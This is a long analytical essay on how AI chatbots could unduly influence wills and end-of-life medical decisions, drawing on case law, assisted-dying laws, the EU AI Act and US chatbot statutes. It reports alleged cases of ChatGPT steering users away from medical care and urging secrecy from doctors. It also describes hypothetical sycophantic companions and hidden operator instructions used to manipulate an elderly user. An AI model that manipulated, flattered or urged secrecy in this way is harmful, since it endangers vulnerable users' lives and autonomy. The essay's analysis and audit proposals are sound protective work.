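In the Harvard Gazette's *Should AI be used in end of life medical decisions* (2025), a bioethicist suggests that AI could give patients a useful picture of what to expect, free of the fear and family loyalties that affect human judgment. But the bioethicist is very reluctant to let AI make the decision itself.

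A personal companion poses a particular problem because it may have helped to form the wishes it reports. If the widow's chatbot talked to her for a year about what makes life worth living, its account of her wishes would probably be accurate, even if the chatbot gave her those wishes. This could mislead an evaluator. For example, ACPAgent's agreement rate rose by 12 percentage points when participants adopted its view, so a more persuasive agent would have seemed to represent their wishes more faithfully.

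Human agents can shape a patient's wishes too. A husband who has argued against ventilators for forty years may have persuaded his wife to oppose them, and may then correctly report that she does. But their children and friends have usually heard her discuss the subject and can object if he exaggerates. Conversations with an AI companion are private, so there may be no outside witness to its influence on the patient.

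A chatbot that never interacted with the patient avoids this problem but can report little about the patient's wishes. Its decision would reflect its training and instructions, so it would be hard to call it the patient's choice. As a middle option, a system could be limited to quoting what the patient said and when, and patients could record their choices before hearing any recommendation. Sim and colleagues used that order, and the nine reversals are visible only because of it. One participant also wanted a person to see that she had gone through the process, because it felt cold with "just me and the bot".

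### Who gains from a steer

A court looking for suspicious circumstances has less to go on with a directive refusing a ventilator than with a will, because the directive doesn't show who would gain financially, as a will usually does. Another participant in the ACPAgent study raised the right question when he said that trust depended on who owned and ran the bot.

A hospital's funding can give it a financial interest in patients accepting or declining treatment. A hospital that charges for each procedure earns more when patients accept, while one with a fixed budget or a fixed payment per admission saves money when they decline. Insurers generally save money when patients decline, too. A care home may lose income when a resident dies, but may also want fewer emergencies for its staff to manage.

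These interests are often respectable, and researchers state them openly. The registration for the larger default trial, the University of Pennsylvania's *Default options in advance directives*, lists reducing resource use as a goal alongside improving patients' quality of life. Wang and Chu suggest that their chatbot could reduce unnecessary hospital stays and the burden on staff. A hospital that bought a similar tool mainly to save money could describe it in the same words. The tool might not save money, though, since the slanted forms in the larger trial did not lower the cost of inpatient care.

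Cost may favour less treatment, but much of the existing pressure is towards more. *Value Placed on Comfort vs Life Prolongation* followed dialysis patients, most of whom had never recorded their preferences. Most of those who died received intensive care near the end, whether they had said they valued comfort or a longer life. In *Advance care planning (ACP) to promote receipt of value-concordant care*, planning helped patients who put comfort first to get the care they wanted, but did not help those who wanted their lives prolonged. A tool that encourages planning may therefore serve patients who prioritise comfort better than those who want a longer life, even if its wording is balanced.

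Relatives can also press for or against treatment. A son may want his mother kept alive because he cannot face losing her, or because he lives in her house and depends on her pension. He may want treatment to stop because she is suffering, or because care-home fees are using up his inheritance. In the ACPAgent workshops, a widow chose CPR in most of the scenarios, although she did not think it very effective, because she wanted her children to know that somebody had tried. Nobody had pressed her, and sparing one's children guilt is as good a reason as any other. Her directive would have read the same if a chatbot had suggested that reason to her.

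The nephew who wrote secret instructions for his aunt's chatbot could also use them to influence her care directive. If he stands to inherit the house, he would get it sooner under a directive that refuses treatment, and the directive need not mention him. Many US states would bar him from witnessing it because he is an heir, but that rule would not stop him from writing the chatbot's instructions.

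## Consent, refusal of treatment and assisted dying

Most people who press a patient to accept or refuse treatment gain no property by it. In those cases, a court has only the patient's words and the circumstances in which the patient said them. The leading English case on how to judge these is the Court of Appeal's *Re T* (1992).

### Re T: a refusal after time alone with a parent

Miss T, aged about 20, was 34 weeks pregnant when she was in a road accident on 1 July 1992. By the weekend she was in hospital with pneumonia, in severe pain and on pethidine, a narcotic painkiller. Her mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness, and committed Witnesses refuse blood transfusions. Miss T had never joined the faith, and had told her father a few weeks earlier that she was not a Witness.

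On the Sunday afternoon, after some time alone with her mother, she told a nurse that she did not want a transfusion, although nobody had suggested one. That night she was alone with her mother again in an ambulance, and she repeated the refusal soon after arriving at the maternity unit. She asked whether the doctors could use "other things", such as sugar solutions. A doctor said that they could, though these carried oxygen less effectively, and that a caesarean did not often require a transfusion. She then signed a refusal form that nobody had read or explained to her. Her baby was stillborn. By the end of Monday she was in intensive care, where the consultant would have given her blood without hesitation if she had not refused it.

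Her father and her boyfriend went to court. A judge heard them at his lodgings after 11 p.m. on the Wednesday, took evidence from the doctor by telephone, and declared a transfusion lawful at 1.30 a.m. At a full hearing on the Friday, he decided that the mother's influence had not been undue, but that the refusal did not cover an emergency which nobody had warned Miss T about. Miss T's mother never told the court what she had said to her daughter. The Court of Appeal upheld the judge's order, though two of its judges, Lord Donaldson and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, added that there was abundant evidence of undue influence.

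Lord Donaldson explained that a patient may take advice, and that the persuasion may be very strong, provided the decision is still the patient's own. Doctors should ask whether the patient means the refusal or is "merely saying it for a quiet life", to satisfy someone else, or because the patient can no longer think independently. He picked out two considerations that can be crucial:

- The strength of the patient's will. Someone who is very tired, in pain or depressed is much less able to resist.
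- The persuader's relationship to the patient. Parents and spouses can have more influence than other people, and religious arguments from someone close have added force.

This resembles Wilde's test for wills, which Butler-Sloss quoted. But the third judge, Lord Justice Staughton, thought the cases on property and contract did not apply to medical treatment, and Butler-Sloss agreed. Under his test, a refusal is invalid if outside influence moved the patient so far from what she wanted that the law "regards it as undue". That is circular, and he admitted he could not be more precise. None of the judges presumed undue influence from the relationship between mother and daughter. Lord Donaldson said only that such a relationship should alert doctors to the possibility.

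*Re T* protects patients better than the law of wills protects testators in two ways. Lord Donaldson would resolve doubt about whether a refusal is genuine in favour of preserving life. He also said that misinforming a patient, "whether or not innocently", may invalidate a refusal. The will of the man in Leeds whose chatbot misinformed him about his partner's inheritance would probably stand, because the nearest ground of challenge is fraud, which requires dishonesty. A patient who refused an operation because of a similar mistake would have a much better argument, since the court would not have to decide whether a language model can be dishonest.

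The test can be hard to meet when the patient is not in Miss T's condition. In 2002 the Court of Appeal heard the case of Mr U, who had agreed that a fertility clinic could keep his sperm for his wife to use after his death. He withdrew that consent under pressure from the clinic, then died unexpectedly. According to the judgment, published by the online law library BAILII, his widow argued undue influence, and the first judge found the decision finely balanced. Although the couple were vulnerable and already committed to the treatment, she lost because the pressure had not overborne his will.

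### A refusal after talking with a chatbot

Suppose a 78-year-old man is in hospital with pneumonia that his doctors expect to cure. He cannot sleep, and at three in the morning he talks to the companion chatbot he has used since his wife died. At breakfast he tells a nurse that he does not want a ventilator under any circumstances.

Lord Donaldson's question about strength of will applies unchanged, because it concerns the patient, whoever or whatever is persuading him. The man is exhausted and breathless, so he would be easier to overbear than he was a month earlier. The chatbot is also available when his daughter has gone home and the ward is short of staff.

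The question about the relationship is harder. Lord Donaldson's examples were parents, spouses and religious advisers, but a companion chatbot could also qualify if the man relied on it in a similar way. A doctor would want to know whether he usually followed its advice and whether it had raised the subject of ventilators. If he had told his family for years that he never wanted one, the conversation would hardly matter. If the chatbot had told him that people of his age never come off a ventilator, his refusal might be invalid because he was misinformed, even if the conversation had been gentle.

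In a recent case in San Francisco, Scott Winters, a former pastor, is suing OpenAI, alleging something close to the religious persuasion in *Re T*. Tech Justice Law, one of the groups behind the case, says ChatGPT used his faith and trust to coach him away from hospital while he developed blood clots in both lungs, and that he nearly died. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes the alleged advice as often couched in spiritual guidance. Miss T's mother held the belief she pressed on her daughter, whereas a chatbot that tends to agree with its users could produce religious arguments for a believer of any faith.

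It would also be dangerous to let any conversation with a chatbot cast doubt on a refusal, because a doctor who disliked a patient's decision could then use the conversation as a reason to override it. Lord Donaldson said that an adult with capacity may refuse treatment for reasons that are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". Doctors who override a real refusal can also be liable. In *Malette v. Shulman*, a Canadian court upheld an award of $20,000 to a woman who had received a life-saving transfusion although she carried a card refusing blood. Staughton thought that a surgeon who misjudged whether a refusal was valid could be liable in damages whether or not they treated the patient, and he found no authority that good faith was a defence.

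The man with pneumonia is awake, so his doctors do not have to guess what he wants. They can correct what he has misunderstood and try to change his mind, which Lord Donaldson expressly allowed. If he still refuses once he is rested and has the facts, they should accept his decision.

### How assisted-dying laws check for pressure

Patients can refuse treatment without anyone's permission, but they must pass checks by other people before they can get help to die. The table compares these checks in California, in Canada and in the bill that the House of Commons rejected in September 2026. The details of the bill come from *UK End of Life Bill* (Nugent, 2026), written by a campaigner who supported the bill.

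| Law | What the request must be free from | Who checks | Minimum delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Coercion or undue influence "by another person" | Two doctors, one of whom must ask the patient about pressure in private; two witnesses to the written request | 48 hours between two spoken requests |
| Canada | External pressure | Two independent doctors or nurse practitioners; one independent witness to the written request | None if natural death is reasonably foreseeable, otherwise 90 days for the assessment |
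| Rejected bill for England and Wales | Coercion or pressure | Two doctors, then a review panel | Seven days between the doctors' assessments, then usually 14 days for reflection |

California requires the doctor to ask the patient in private whether they feel coerced or unduly influenced by another person. This is a good safeguard against a domineering son, because he can't be in the room. It is a much weaker one against a chatbot, because a patient whom a chatbot has convinced could truthfully answer no. Canada's phrase "external pressure" could cover pressure from a chatbot, but not persuasion without pressure.

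None of the three tells the people checking to ask about AI. Unless they asked anyway, they would learn about a patient's conversations with one only if the patient mentioned them. A doctor could ask whom the patient has talked to about dying, whether that includes an AI, and what it suggested. The answers would be incomplete, since people forget conversations and retell them more neatly than they happened, but they might reveal that a patient's reasons rest on a false prognosis.

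Waiting periods have a similar weakness. A two-week wait gives a patient time to recover from a bad few days or from one relative's visit. But the patient can talk to a chatbot every night of the wait, and the experiments on political persuasion suggest that even one chat can have an effect that lasts longer than two weeks.

Doctors also miss much of the abuse committed by people. In a January 2026 House of Lords debate about whether AI should have any part in assisted dying, Baroness O'Loan, an independent member, said that doctors suspect only 5% of cases of elder abuse.

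### The amendment to bar AI

The debate on 30 January 2026 concerned an earlier version of the same bill. Baroness Coffey, a Conservative, had proposed an amendment stating that AI "must not be used to carry out any functions" under it (Church in Parliament, *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill*, 2026). She called the amendment blunt and said she wanted at least to have the debate. She feared "a world of chatbots that removes the human element" (Parallel Parliament, *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill Debate*). She had once received an answer from ChatGPT that wrongly described her as a former director of Britain's financial regulator.

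O'Loan supported the amendment. She quoted the AI Security Institute's finding that models become more persuasive as they grow, and warned of "automated coercion", in which a chatbot or voice agent subtly persuades someone to make certain end-of-life choices. She said that nothing would prevent a chatbot from putting assisted dying ahead of palliative care in its answers. She also worried that software for predicting how long patients will live could, if trained on biased data, label people in some groups as terminally ill too readily and so affect which options they heard about. The bill also did not prohibit a device for taking the lethal drug from using AI to confirm a patient's capacity at the last moment, perhaps from a blink or a spoken command.

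What O'Loan called "automated coercion" was persuasion. Under *Re T*, even strong persuasion is acceptable if the patient still decides independently, and the bill's test of coercion or pressure might well not have covered it either. The amendment would probably not have helped, because it would have kept AI out of the work of the doctors and the panel, and a patient's own chatbot carries out no function under an Act of Parliament. It might have applied if a doctor sent a patient to an official chatbot for information, which O'Loan thought the bill allowed.

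The Bishop of Hereford thought the ban was too blunt for a different reason. AI tools already read scans and X-rays, frequently as well as clinicians or better, and a complete ban could deprive dying patients of an accurate diagnosis. He wanted to keep those tools but exclude a general-purpose AI, "still to be developed", from the decision itself. The chatbots people use now fit neither category, yet one could interview a patient about their reasons for wanting to die. Drawing the line by task would be more useful, so that software could help estimate a prognosis but a person would have to judge whether the request was voluntary.

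Earlier in the same sitting, Lord Falconer, who was taking the bill through the Lords, had complained that its scrutiny was taking "disproportionately long". He cited Butler-Sloss, by then a member of the House, who had said that they must "get through" it. Peers had tabled hundreds of amendments, and the bill ran out of time amid accusations of deliberate delay (Macdonald, 2026, *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament*). The proposed ban on AI lapsed with it.

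The Labour MP Lauren Edwards introduced an almost identical bill on 17 June 2026 (Bone, 2026, *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons*), and MPs rejected it by 16 votes in September. Thirty-seven Labour MPs who had supported the first bill at its final Commons vote in June 2025 did not vote for the second (Mullock, 2026, *Assisted dying's journey through Parliament comes to a halt*). Evangelicals Now's *MPs vote against assisted suicide bill* calls another attempt unlikely for several years. Jersey, which makes its own laws, was close to legalising assisted dying in July (The Irish Times, 2026, *Assisted dying close to becoming law in Jersey*).

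Mullock, a professor of health law, describes a central objection to the bill, which is that people who cannot get good palliative care, or who fear becoming a burden because social care is inadequate, may not be choosing freely. This also complicates any test for pressure, because no particular person is applying it. A chatbot could add to that pressure merely by telling a patient, accurately, how long the wait is for a carer.

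### Bowen Wan and advice to keep a secret

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon who had controlled her epilepsy with medication for years, died in February 2026. In October her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her medication and told her to hide this from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026). In their complaint, they say she reduced her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death.

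Although Wan was not dying and nothing in these reports suggests that she wanted to die, her case is relevant because of the alleged advice about secrecy. Secrecy is one of the Restatement's suspicious circumstances for wills, although it counts for less when it was the testator's own idea. A court would therefore want to know whether Wan or the chatbot first suggested keeping the plan from her doctors. If the chatbot did, that would be worse than an error about dosage, because a neurologist who knew about the plan could have corrected the dosage.

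Her parents are bringing product-liability claims rather than asking a court to set aside a decision. They also allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They argue that OpenAI gave its model a hard limit on copyright but let users override its medical guidance. If that is true, the company was able to enforce a hard limit but did not do so for medical guidance.

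*Re T* would not have protected Wan. Miss T told a nurse that she refused treatment, so her father, her doctors and eventually a judge could question the decision. Someone who stops taking tablets at home, or a man who decides at a chatbot's suggestion not to call an ambulance, does not state a refusal to anyone who could question it.

### Why protection has to come before the act

A court can overturn a will after the person who made it has died, but it cannot help a patient who died because undue influence led her to refuse a ventilator. Her family might win damages, and California makes it a felony to coerce someone into requesting lethal drugs, but these remedies protect patients only if they deter such conduct in the first place.

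The difference also affects how much doubt should be enough to act on. Let *p* be the probability that a refusal is not really the patient's own. Suppose that wrongly letting a patient die is nine times as bad as wrongly treating one. Doctors who cannot wait should then treat if

9 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 10%.

The figure of nine is invented, and Lord Donaldson gave no figures, but his rule that doubt favours life has the same logic. By contrast, a challenge to a will based on a 10% chance of undue influence would fail.

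Overriding or delaying a patient's decision can also do permanent harm, and how much depends on the patient. For a committed Jehovah's Witness, an unwanted transfusion is a grave and permanent wrong. Someone with a few painful weeks to live cannot get back two weeks lost to an unnecessary inquiry. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason for quick checks before acting on a request, but not for refusing every request that an AI might have influenced.

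English courts can move quickly when somebody alerts them. The judge in *Re T* gave his first ruling within about eleven hours of hearing about the case. In 2012, in a case about a son accused of bullying his elderly parents, the Court of Appeal confirmed that the High Court can protect adults who have mental capacity but are under someone else's coercion or undue influence. A judge can order a son to stay away from his mother, but it is less clear what order a judge would make about a chatbot that she wants to keep using.

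Both powers depend on somebody noticing in time. In *Re T*, the patient's father noticed. He distrusted his former wife and telephoned his own mother for support. If Wan kept her plan from her doctors, as her parents allege, OpenAI may have been the only party able to intervene.

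## Limits on AI conduct drawn from the legal tests

Courts usually test for undue influence after someone has signed, but designers need rules that an AI system can follow during the conversation. Lawmakers have already turned one legal concern into such a rule by barring care-home staff from witnessing a resident's appointment of a health-care agent.

The table does something similar for conversational AI. Its contents are proposals derived from the legal tests, and they are not existing law.

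| Legal factor | The system should not | The system may | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part in procuring a will | Suggest an heir, or a reason to cut one out, unprompted | Draft gifts the user has chosen; ask whether the user has overlooked anyone | Talk about who should inherit |
| A drafter, carer or adviser who benefits | Propose or draft a gift to the provider or its partners, or a paid referral | Explain why it won't help, and suggest an independent lawyer | Any gift or payment that would reach them |
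| Full, free and informed thought | Pre-select a treatment option or give only one side | Correct errors; explain evidence that favours one option | Talk about life-sustaining treatment or assisted dying |
| Secrecy | Encourage the user to hide a decision from family, doctors or lawyers | Respect the user's own wish for privacy; help someone who fears a relative | Talk about whom to tell |
| Lack of independent advice | Present itself as a substitute for an independent person | Keep answering after suggesting one | The user moves from general questions to their own will or directive |
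| Haste | Produce a final text on the day the user first raises a major change | Save a draft and send a reminder; skip the pause if time is short | A request for something to sign |
| A changed attitude to relatives | Add accusations, or guess at a relative's motives | Sympathise; take reports of abuse seriously | Any conversation about family |

Several of these limits are stricter than those the law places on people. Under *Hall v Hall*, a friend may lawfully suggest an heir and argue for that choice. But a friend is usually one of several people the person hears from, while a provider's design choice affects every user at once. A program also has no freedom of speech of its own to protect, as Ayres and Balkin point out.

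The limit on suggesting heirs has to cover reasons for cutting someone out as well as the naming of beneficiaries. The widow's chatbot never named the neighbours, but it suggested that a will should reward the people who turn up, which a ban on naming beneficiaries would not have covered. The limit should still let the system ask whether anyone depends on the user, because *Banks v Goodfellow* requires a testator to be able to consider who has a claim on them.

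The ban on gifts to the provider should have no exceptions. It would then be stricter than California's presumption against drafters, which does not cover small gifts or gifts that an independent lawyer has certified. A user who wants to fund her AI companion after her death can go to her own lawyer.

The pause needs exceptions because delay can also defeat a testator's wishes. In the English case *White v Jones* (1995), a man who had cut his two daughters out of his will reconciled with them and asked his solicitors to prepare a new one. The solicitors were slow, and he died before it was ready. The House of Lords made them compensate the daughters. A pause of a night or two is probably long enough for most people, and someone who is dying or due for surgery in the morning should not have to wait at all.

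The limit on criticising relatives is most likely to help the widow, because it applies before she mentions a will. It is also the hardest to follow, since some sons really are neglectful. A chatbot can acknowledge that she feels abandoned without judging her sons' character.

All seven limits should override instructions from whoever sets up the chatbot. Otherwise the nephew could turn them off in the same hidden text where he falsely claimed that the sons planned to sell the house.

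### What the EU AI Act would catch

The EU AI Act contains the closest thing in force to a general ban on improper influence by AI. It is not part of the law of England and Wales, the United States or Canada, but it binds foreign companies that offer AI systems in the EU. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing it on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). Amendments that the European Parliament approved in June left its main provisions in place (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026).

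The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must be met:

- Someone puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person then decides something they would not otherwise have decided.
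- The decision causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not proof that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired.

Neither ban requires intent, so an investigator can avoid the question of what a language model intended, which is hard to prove in a fraud case. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns to manipulate because its training rewards human approval, and sycophancy can arise in a similar way. However, the Commission would not apply Article 5(1)(a) to incidental manipulation by a system whose provider had taken appropriate precautions.

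The harm threshold is easier to meet for directives than for wills. The Commission considers how severe the harm is, how vulnerable the person is and whether the harm can be reversed, so an avoidable death would easily qualify. The widow loses nothing from her will while she is alive. Her sons lose a house, but they never had a right to it. The Act covers financial harm to other people, but it is unclear whether a disappointed heir has suffered significant harm.

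Age counts as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b), and the Commission lists "harmful undue influence" among the things the provision should prevent. The Commission's examples for older people include scams, expensive medical treatments and unnecessary insurance. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability, because anybody may experience it. An isolated widow of 60 would therefore have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), while one of 83 could use Article 5(1)(b) if the chatbot had exploited limitations that came with her age.

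Like Wilde's test, the ban allows lawful persuasion, but the Commission defines it more narrowly than Wilde did. Under its definition, the system must be open about its objectives, provide relevant and accurate information, and support the person's ability to evaluate that information. A chatbot that hides that an animal charity paid to be mentioned would not meet these conditions, though a regulator would still have to show significant harm.

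The Act might also cover one-sided information. The Commission looks to EU consumer law for guidance, under which even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. A care-planning tool that accurately described the comforts of dying at home but left out hospital treatment could therefore risk breaching the Act.

Accidental errors are less likely to count as deception. The Commission suggests that invented facts may not count if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and if the system is not meant for a sensitive field such as health. Under those conditions, a general assistant that misinformed the man in Leeds about his partner's inheritance would probably not be considered deceptive, but a hospital's tool that invented a prognosis might be.

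People who use AI for purely private purposes do not have a deployer's duties under the Act, but the Commission does not treat criminal activity as private. Whether the nephew has those duties could therefore depend on whether his lies amount to a crime.

The Act is probably weakest against slow influence. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that the Act is unlikely to prevent harm that builds up over months of conversations that seem insignificant. The guidelines take cumulative harm into account, but an investigator would still have to find a manipulative technique in the long series of sympathetic replies the widow received.

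A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a regulator. But a fine does not invalidate a will. The Commission also wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly, partly because the penalties are so high.

### American chatbot laws

Sixteen US states passed chatbot laws between January and July 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a Virginia legislative commission. Several states copied California's 2025 law, which followed New York's.

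The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) gives adults two main protections. An operator must tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled. The operator must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. The bill requires a reminder every three hours to take a break, but only for users the operator knows are minors.

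New York also requires a suicide protocol, under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). The Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires a notice telling users, including adults, that they are not talking to a human. The notice must appear at the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and every three hours while it continues.

Neither law covers wills. The widow's companion could remind her every three hours that it is a machine and still turn her against her sons, advise her to keep the new will secret and suggest a gift to its operator. California's chatbot law lets anyone injured by a violation sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, but nothing in this example would violate it.

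The suicide protocols are relevant to treatment decisions, though they may be triggered inappropriately. A dying Californian who tells her AI companion that she plans to use the state's assisted-dying law might receive a hotline number, although that law does not treat such a death as suicide. The same referral could help someone who is refusing treatment because of unrecognised depression. The sensible design is to offer the number and keep answering the user's questions.

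It is also uncertain which products the laws cover. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) compares the two definitions. California exempts systems "used only for" purposes such as customer service and productivity, so its law appears to cover ChatGPT. New York exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed for" such purposes, so it is unclear whether its law covers ChatGPT. A dedicated will-drafting tool probably falls outside both laws because it does not offer companionship.

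The focus on children partly results from federal politics. A White House executive order discouraged states from passing onerous AI laws but exempted child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states therefore concentrated on minors. A Virginia Senate bill would have gone further for adults by requiring large operators to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent and to reduce that risk. The legislature sent the bill for study instead of passing it.

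JCOTS now recommends that chatbots limit sycophancy by default and that users opt in to more intimate versions. This would help the widow more than a notice would, unless she opted in, as many lonely people might.

The UK had no AI-specific statute when the Ada Lovelace Institute examined its law in late 2025. In Tech Policy Press, one of the institute's researchers writes that the stronger existing rules often apply to a product either fully or not at all. An app sold for emotional support, for example, is unlikely to count as a medical device. Someone who received bad legal advice from an AI might have to prove that the AI's developer fell below a standard of care that is still poorly defined.

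### Providers' own policies

Some providers have rules about emotional conversations that go further than these laws. According to Fraser and colleagues, OpenAI's published rules require its models to respect users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs, and its safety measures respond to signs of emotional reliance on the chatbot. If ChatGPT followed these rules consistently, it would be less likely to encourage the widow's anger at her sons. But Fraser and colleagues point out that nobody outside OpenAI can enforce them or easily see how well they work.

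Providers' rules on legal and medical advice mostly concern competence. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited people from using its services to give tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. ChatGPT continued to answer legal and medical questions. Under Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025, a business that used its models to give consumers legal or medical advice had to have a qualified professional review the output first.

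Under a rule like Anthropic's, a lawyer would check a will-drafting service's advice before the customer received it. The customer might then learn that an unmarried partner does not inherit automatically. The rule would not help much when the advice is legally correct and the problem is how the customer came to want the will.

### Why independent advice can cure a presumption

If a woman trusted her adviser completely and then gave him most of her savings, a court may presume undue influence, inferring that he probably abused her trust. Independent advice makes it more likely that she understood the alternatives and still wanted to make the gift. Courts in England and Wales do not presume undue influence over a will, but good advice is still evidence that the testator understood the will and was not coerced.

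Independent advice is only evidence that a gift was made freely, so poor advice may not save the gift. In *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie bin Omar* (1929), a Privy Council appeal from Singapore, an elderly woman gave land to the nephew who managed her affairs. An independent lawyer advised her in good faith, but he did not know that the land was almost everything she owned, and he did not explain that she could safely keep it for life and leave it to her nephew by will. The court set the gift aside.

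In *Etridge*, the House of Lords expected a solicitor giving proper advice to meet the wife without her husband, explain the documents and the risks in plain language, tell her that she had a choice, and check that she wanted to go ahead. The bank had to send the solicitor the financial details, so that the advice would not be uninformed, as it was in *Inche Noriah*. If it was glaringly obvious that the husband was seriously wronging her, the solicitor should refuse to act.

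The adviser needs to know the facts, have no stake in the result, see the client alone and discuss the option of doing nothing. A short meeting that ends in a signed certificate can meet the formal requirements and still fail most of these conditions.

When a chatbot may have influenced the client, the adviser also needs to know about the conversations. The widow's solicitor heard good reasons for the new will, but was not told that a chatbot had spent months agreeing with the widow about her sons. The lawyer in *Inche Noriah* was in much the same position, and advised carefully without knowing the most important fact. A system that recommends a human adviser could therefore offer to collect the relevant passages from the chats for the user to take along. These would be better than a summary written by the chatbot, which might repeat its slant.

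### Whether a second AI could give it

A second AI could not sign California's certificate, which has to come from a lawyer. Where the weight of advice is a question of fact, a court could give some weight to a conversation with a second AI, but probably not much, because the courts in the leading cases assumed that the adviser was a human lawyer with professional duties.

The main practical difficulty would be independence. A second chatbot from the same provider would probably share the first one's training and its tendency to agree. One from another company, with no access to the earlier conversations and nothing to gain, would be better. But it would still have only the widow's account, in which her sons never ring, and might also take her side. Its designers could reduce that risk by having it argue for keeping the old will and ask what the sons would say.

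The live warnings that Smith and colleagues tested worked well, but they relied on the agent's plan, which an outside system would not have. A chatbot's refusal is also less of an obstacle than a solicitor's, because the user can easily switch to another chatbot.

A second AI is therefore most useful for preparing someone to see a human adviser, for example by listing the questions to ask and the documents to bring. It is also better than nothing for a person who would otherwise consult nobody, provided it does not present its help as independent legal advice.

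### The competent adult's right to information

Adults with capacity may make foolish wills and refuse treatment for no reason, so restricting what a machine tells them can seem patronising. In the United States, there may also be a constitutional objection. JCOTS notes that the First Amendment protects a right to listen as well as a right to speak, though it is too early to know whether anyone will use this argument against state chatbot laws.

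Most of the proposed limits restrict what the system does unprompted and leave the user free to seek information. A man who asks for the arguments for and against leaving everything to one child should get a full answer. He should also be able to skip the pause and decline the suggestion to see a lawyer. The ban on benefiting the provider does restrict him, but only in that he must get help elsewhere if he wants to leave the provider a gift.

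If users can skip the pause, the nephew could press the skip button on his aunt's tablet. That risk seems acceptable because a pause was always unlikely to stop a determined influencer. Letting users skip the limits on secrecy or on accusing relatives would be unacceptable, because those limits protect her from the chatbot itself.

Making a companion less willing to take sides can also distress people who already use it. Fraser and colleagues describe users' reports of emotional loss after OpenAI made ChatGPT less emotionally expressive, and a similar reaction when Replika tried to reduce dependence. Providers should therefore make the change gradually and explain it beforehand.

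### People who cannot afford a lawyer

If a chatbot keeps telling people to see a solicitor, those who cannot afford one may give up and die without a will. Their estate then passes under the intestacy rules, which in England and Wales leave an unmarried partner nothing. This could be a worse outcome than a will made with slightly too much help from a chatbot.

A compulsory pause and referral could do more harm than good. Suppose that 1,000 people ask a chatbot for a finished will, and the rule causes 50 of them to give up on making one while preventing five wills that resulted from improper influence. The rule does more good than harm only if those five wills would have been, on average, more than ten times as bad as having no will.

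This is a strong argument against making legal advice compulsory, and it is why the chatbot may keep answering under the rules in the table. The chatbot should save the draft, send a reminder and explain how to sign and witness the will properly. It can also point to cheaper help. Some British charities pay for solicitors to write simple wills for older people, hoping for a legacy but not requiring one. The charity may benefit from the will, but the solicitor's duty is to the client, so this is still much better than no advice.

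Limits that don't disadvantage the user should apply regardless of the user's income. For example, barring a chatbot from recommending its own provider as an heir doesn't make anyone less able to make a will.

### Neutrality and mistakes

A system required to give balanced information could become useless when the user is wrong. The voice assistant that Rahman and colleagues tested had this weakness because its rules kept it from correcting a patient's misunderstanding. If Bowen Wan's parents are right about what ChatGPT told her, she needed a clear warning about stopping her epilepsy medication, not a list of advantages and disadvantages.

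A chatbot should therefore be balanced about choices that depend on the patient's values and accurate about matters of fact. The patient decides whether a few more weeks of life are worth a ventilator, but if he is wrong about whether people his age ever come off one, the chatbot should correct him, even if the correction changes his decision. This fits *Re T*, under which misinformation may invalidate a refusal.

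A system can steer a patient away from an option while saying only true things, if it corrects the mistakes that favour that option and leaves the others alone. Designers should require it to correct mistakes whichever option they favour. Testers can check this by giving it matched patients with opposite misunderstandings.

Experiments by Halpern and colleagues suggest that no presentation can be perfectly neutral. A care-planning tool could vary the order of options between patients and ask about their goals before describing any treatment. If it also recorded their initial choice, as Sim and colleagues did, a doctor could ask about any later change.

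## Testing systems for improper influence

A care-planning tool can give reasonable answers in every conversation and still lead more patients to choose comfort care than would have chosen it without the tool. Reading a handful of conversations would not reveal this, so an auditor would have to compare the choices of many people who used the tool with those of similar people who did not. Simulated users, either scripted or played by an AI, make this practical because an auditor can repeat the same case hundreds of times without involving anyone who is ill.

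### An audit step by step

Suppose a hospital wants to audit a tool before patients use it. The procedure below is a proposal, not an established standard.

1. Test the complete product, including its standing instructions and memory, and record the version and date. A test of the bare language model would miss whatever the hospital's instructions add.
2. Write personas with fixed values. One might be a retired bus driver with heart failure who wants to stay at home and dreads machines. Another might accept almost any treatment to live until a grandchild is born. Write several versions of each that differ only in susceptibility, such as rested or exhausted, and surrounded by friends or alone.
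3. Ask palliative-care doctors who have not seen the tool which choice fits each persona's values. "Either" is an acceptable answer.
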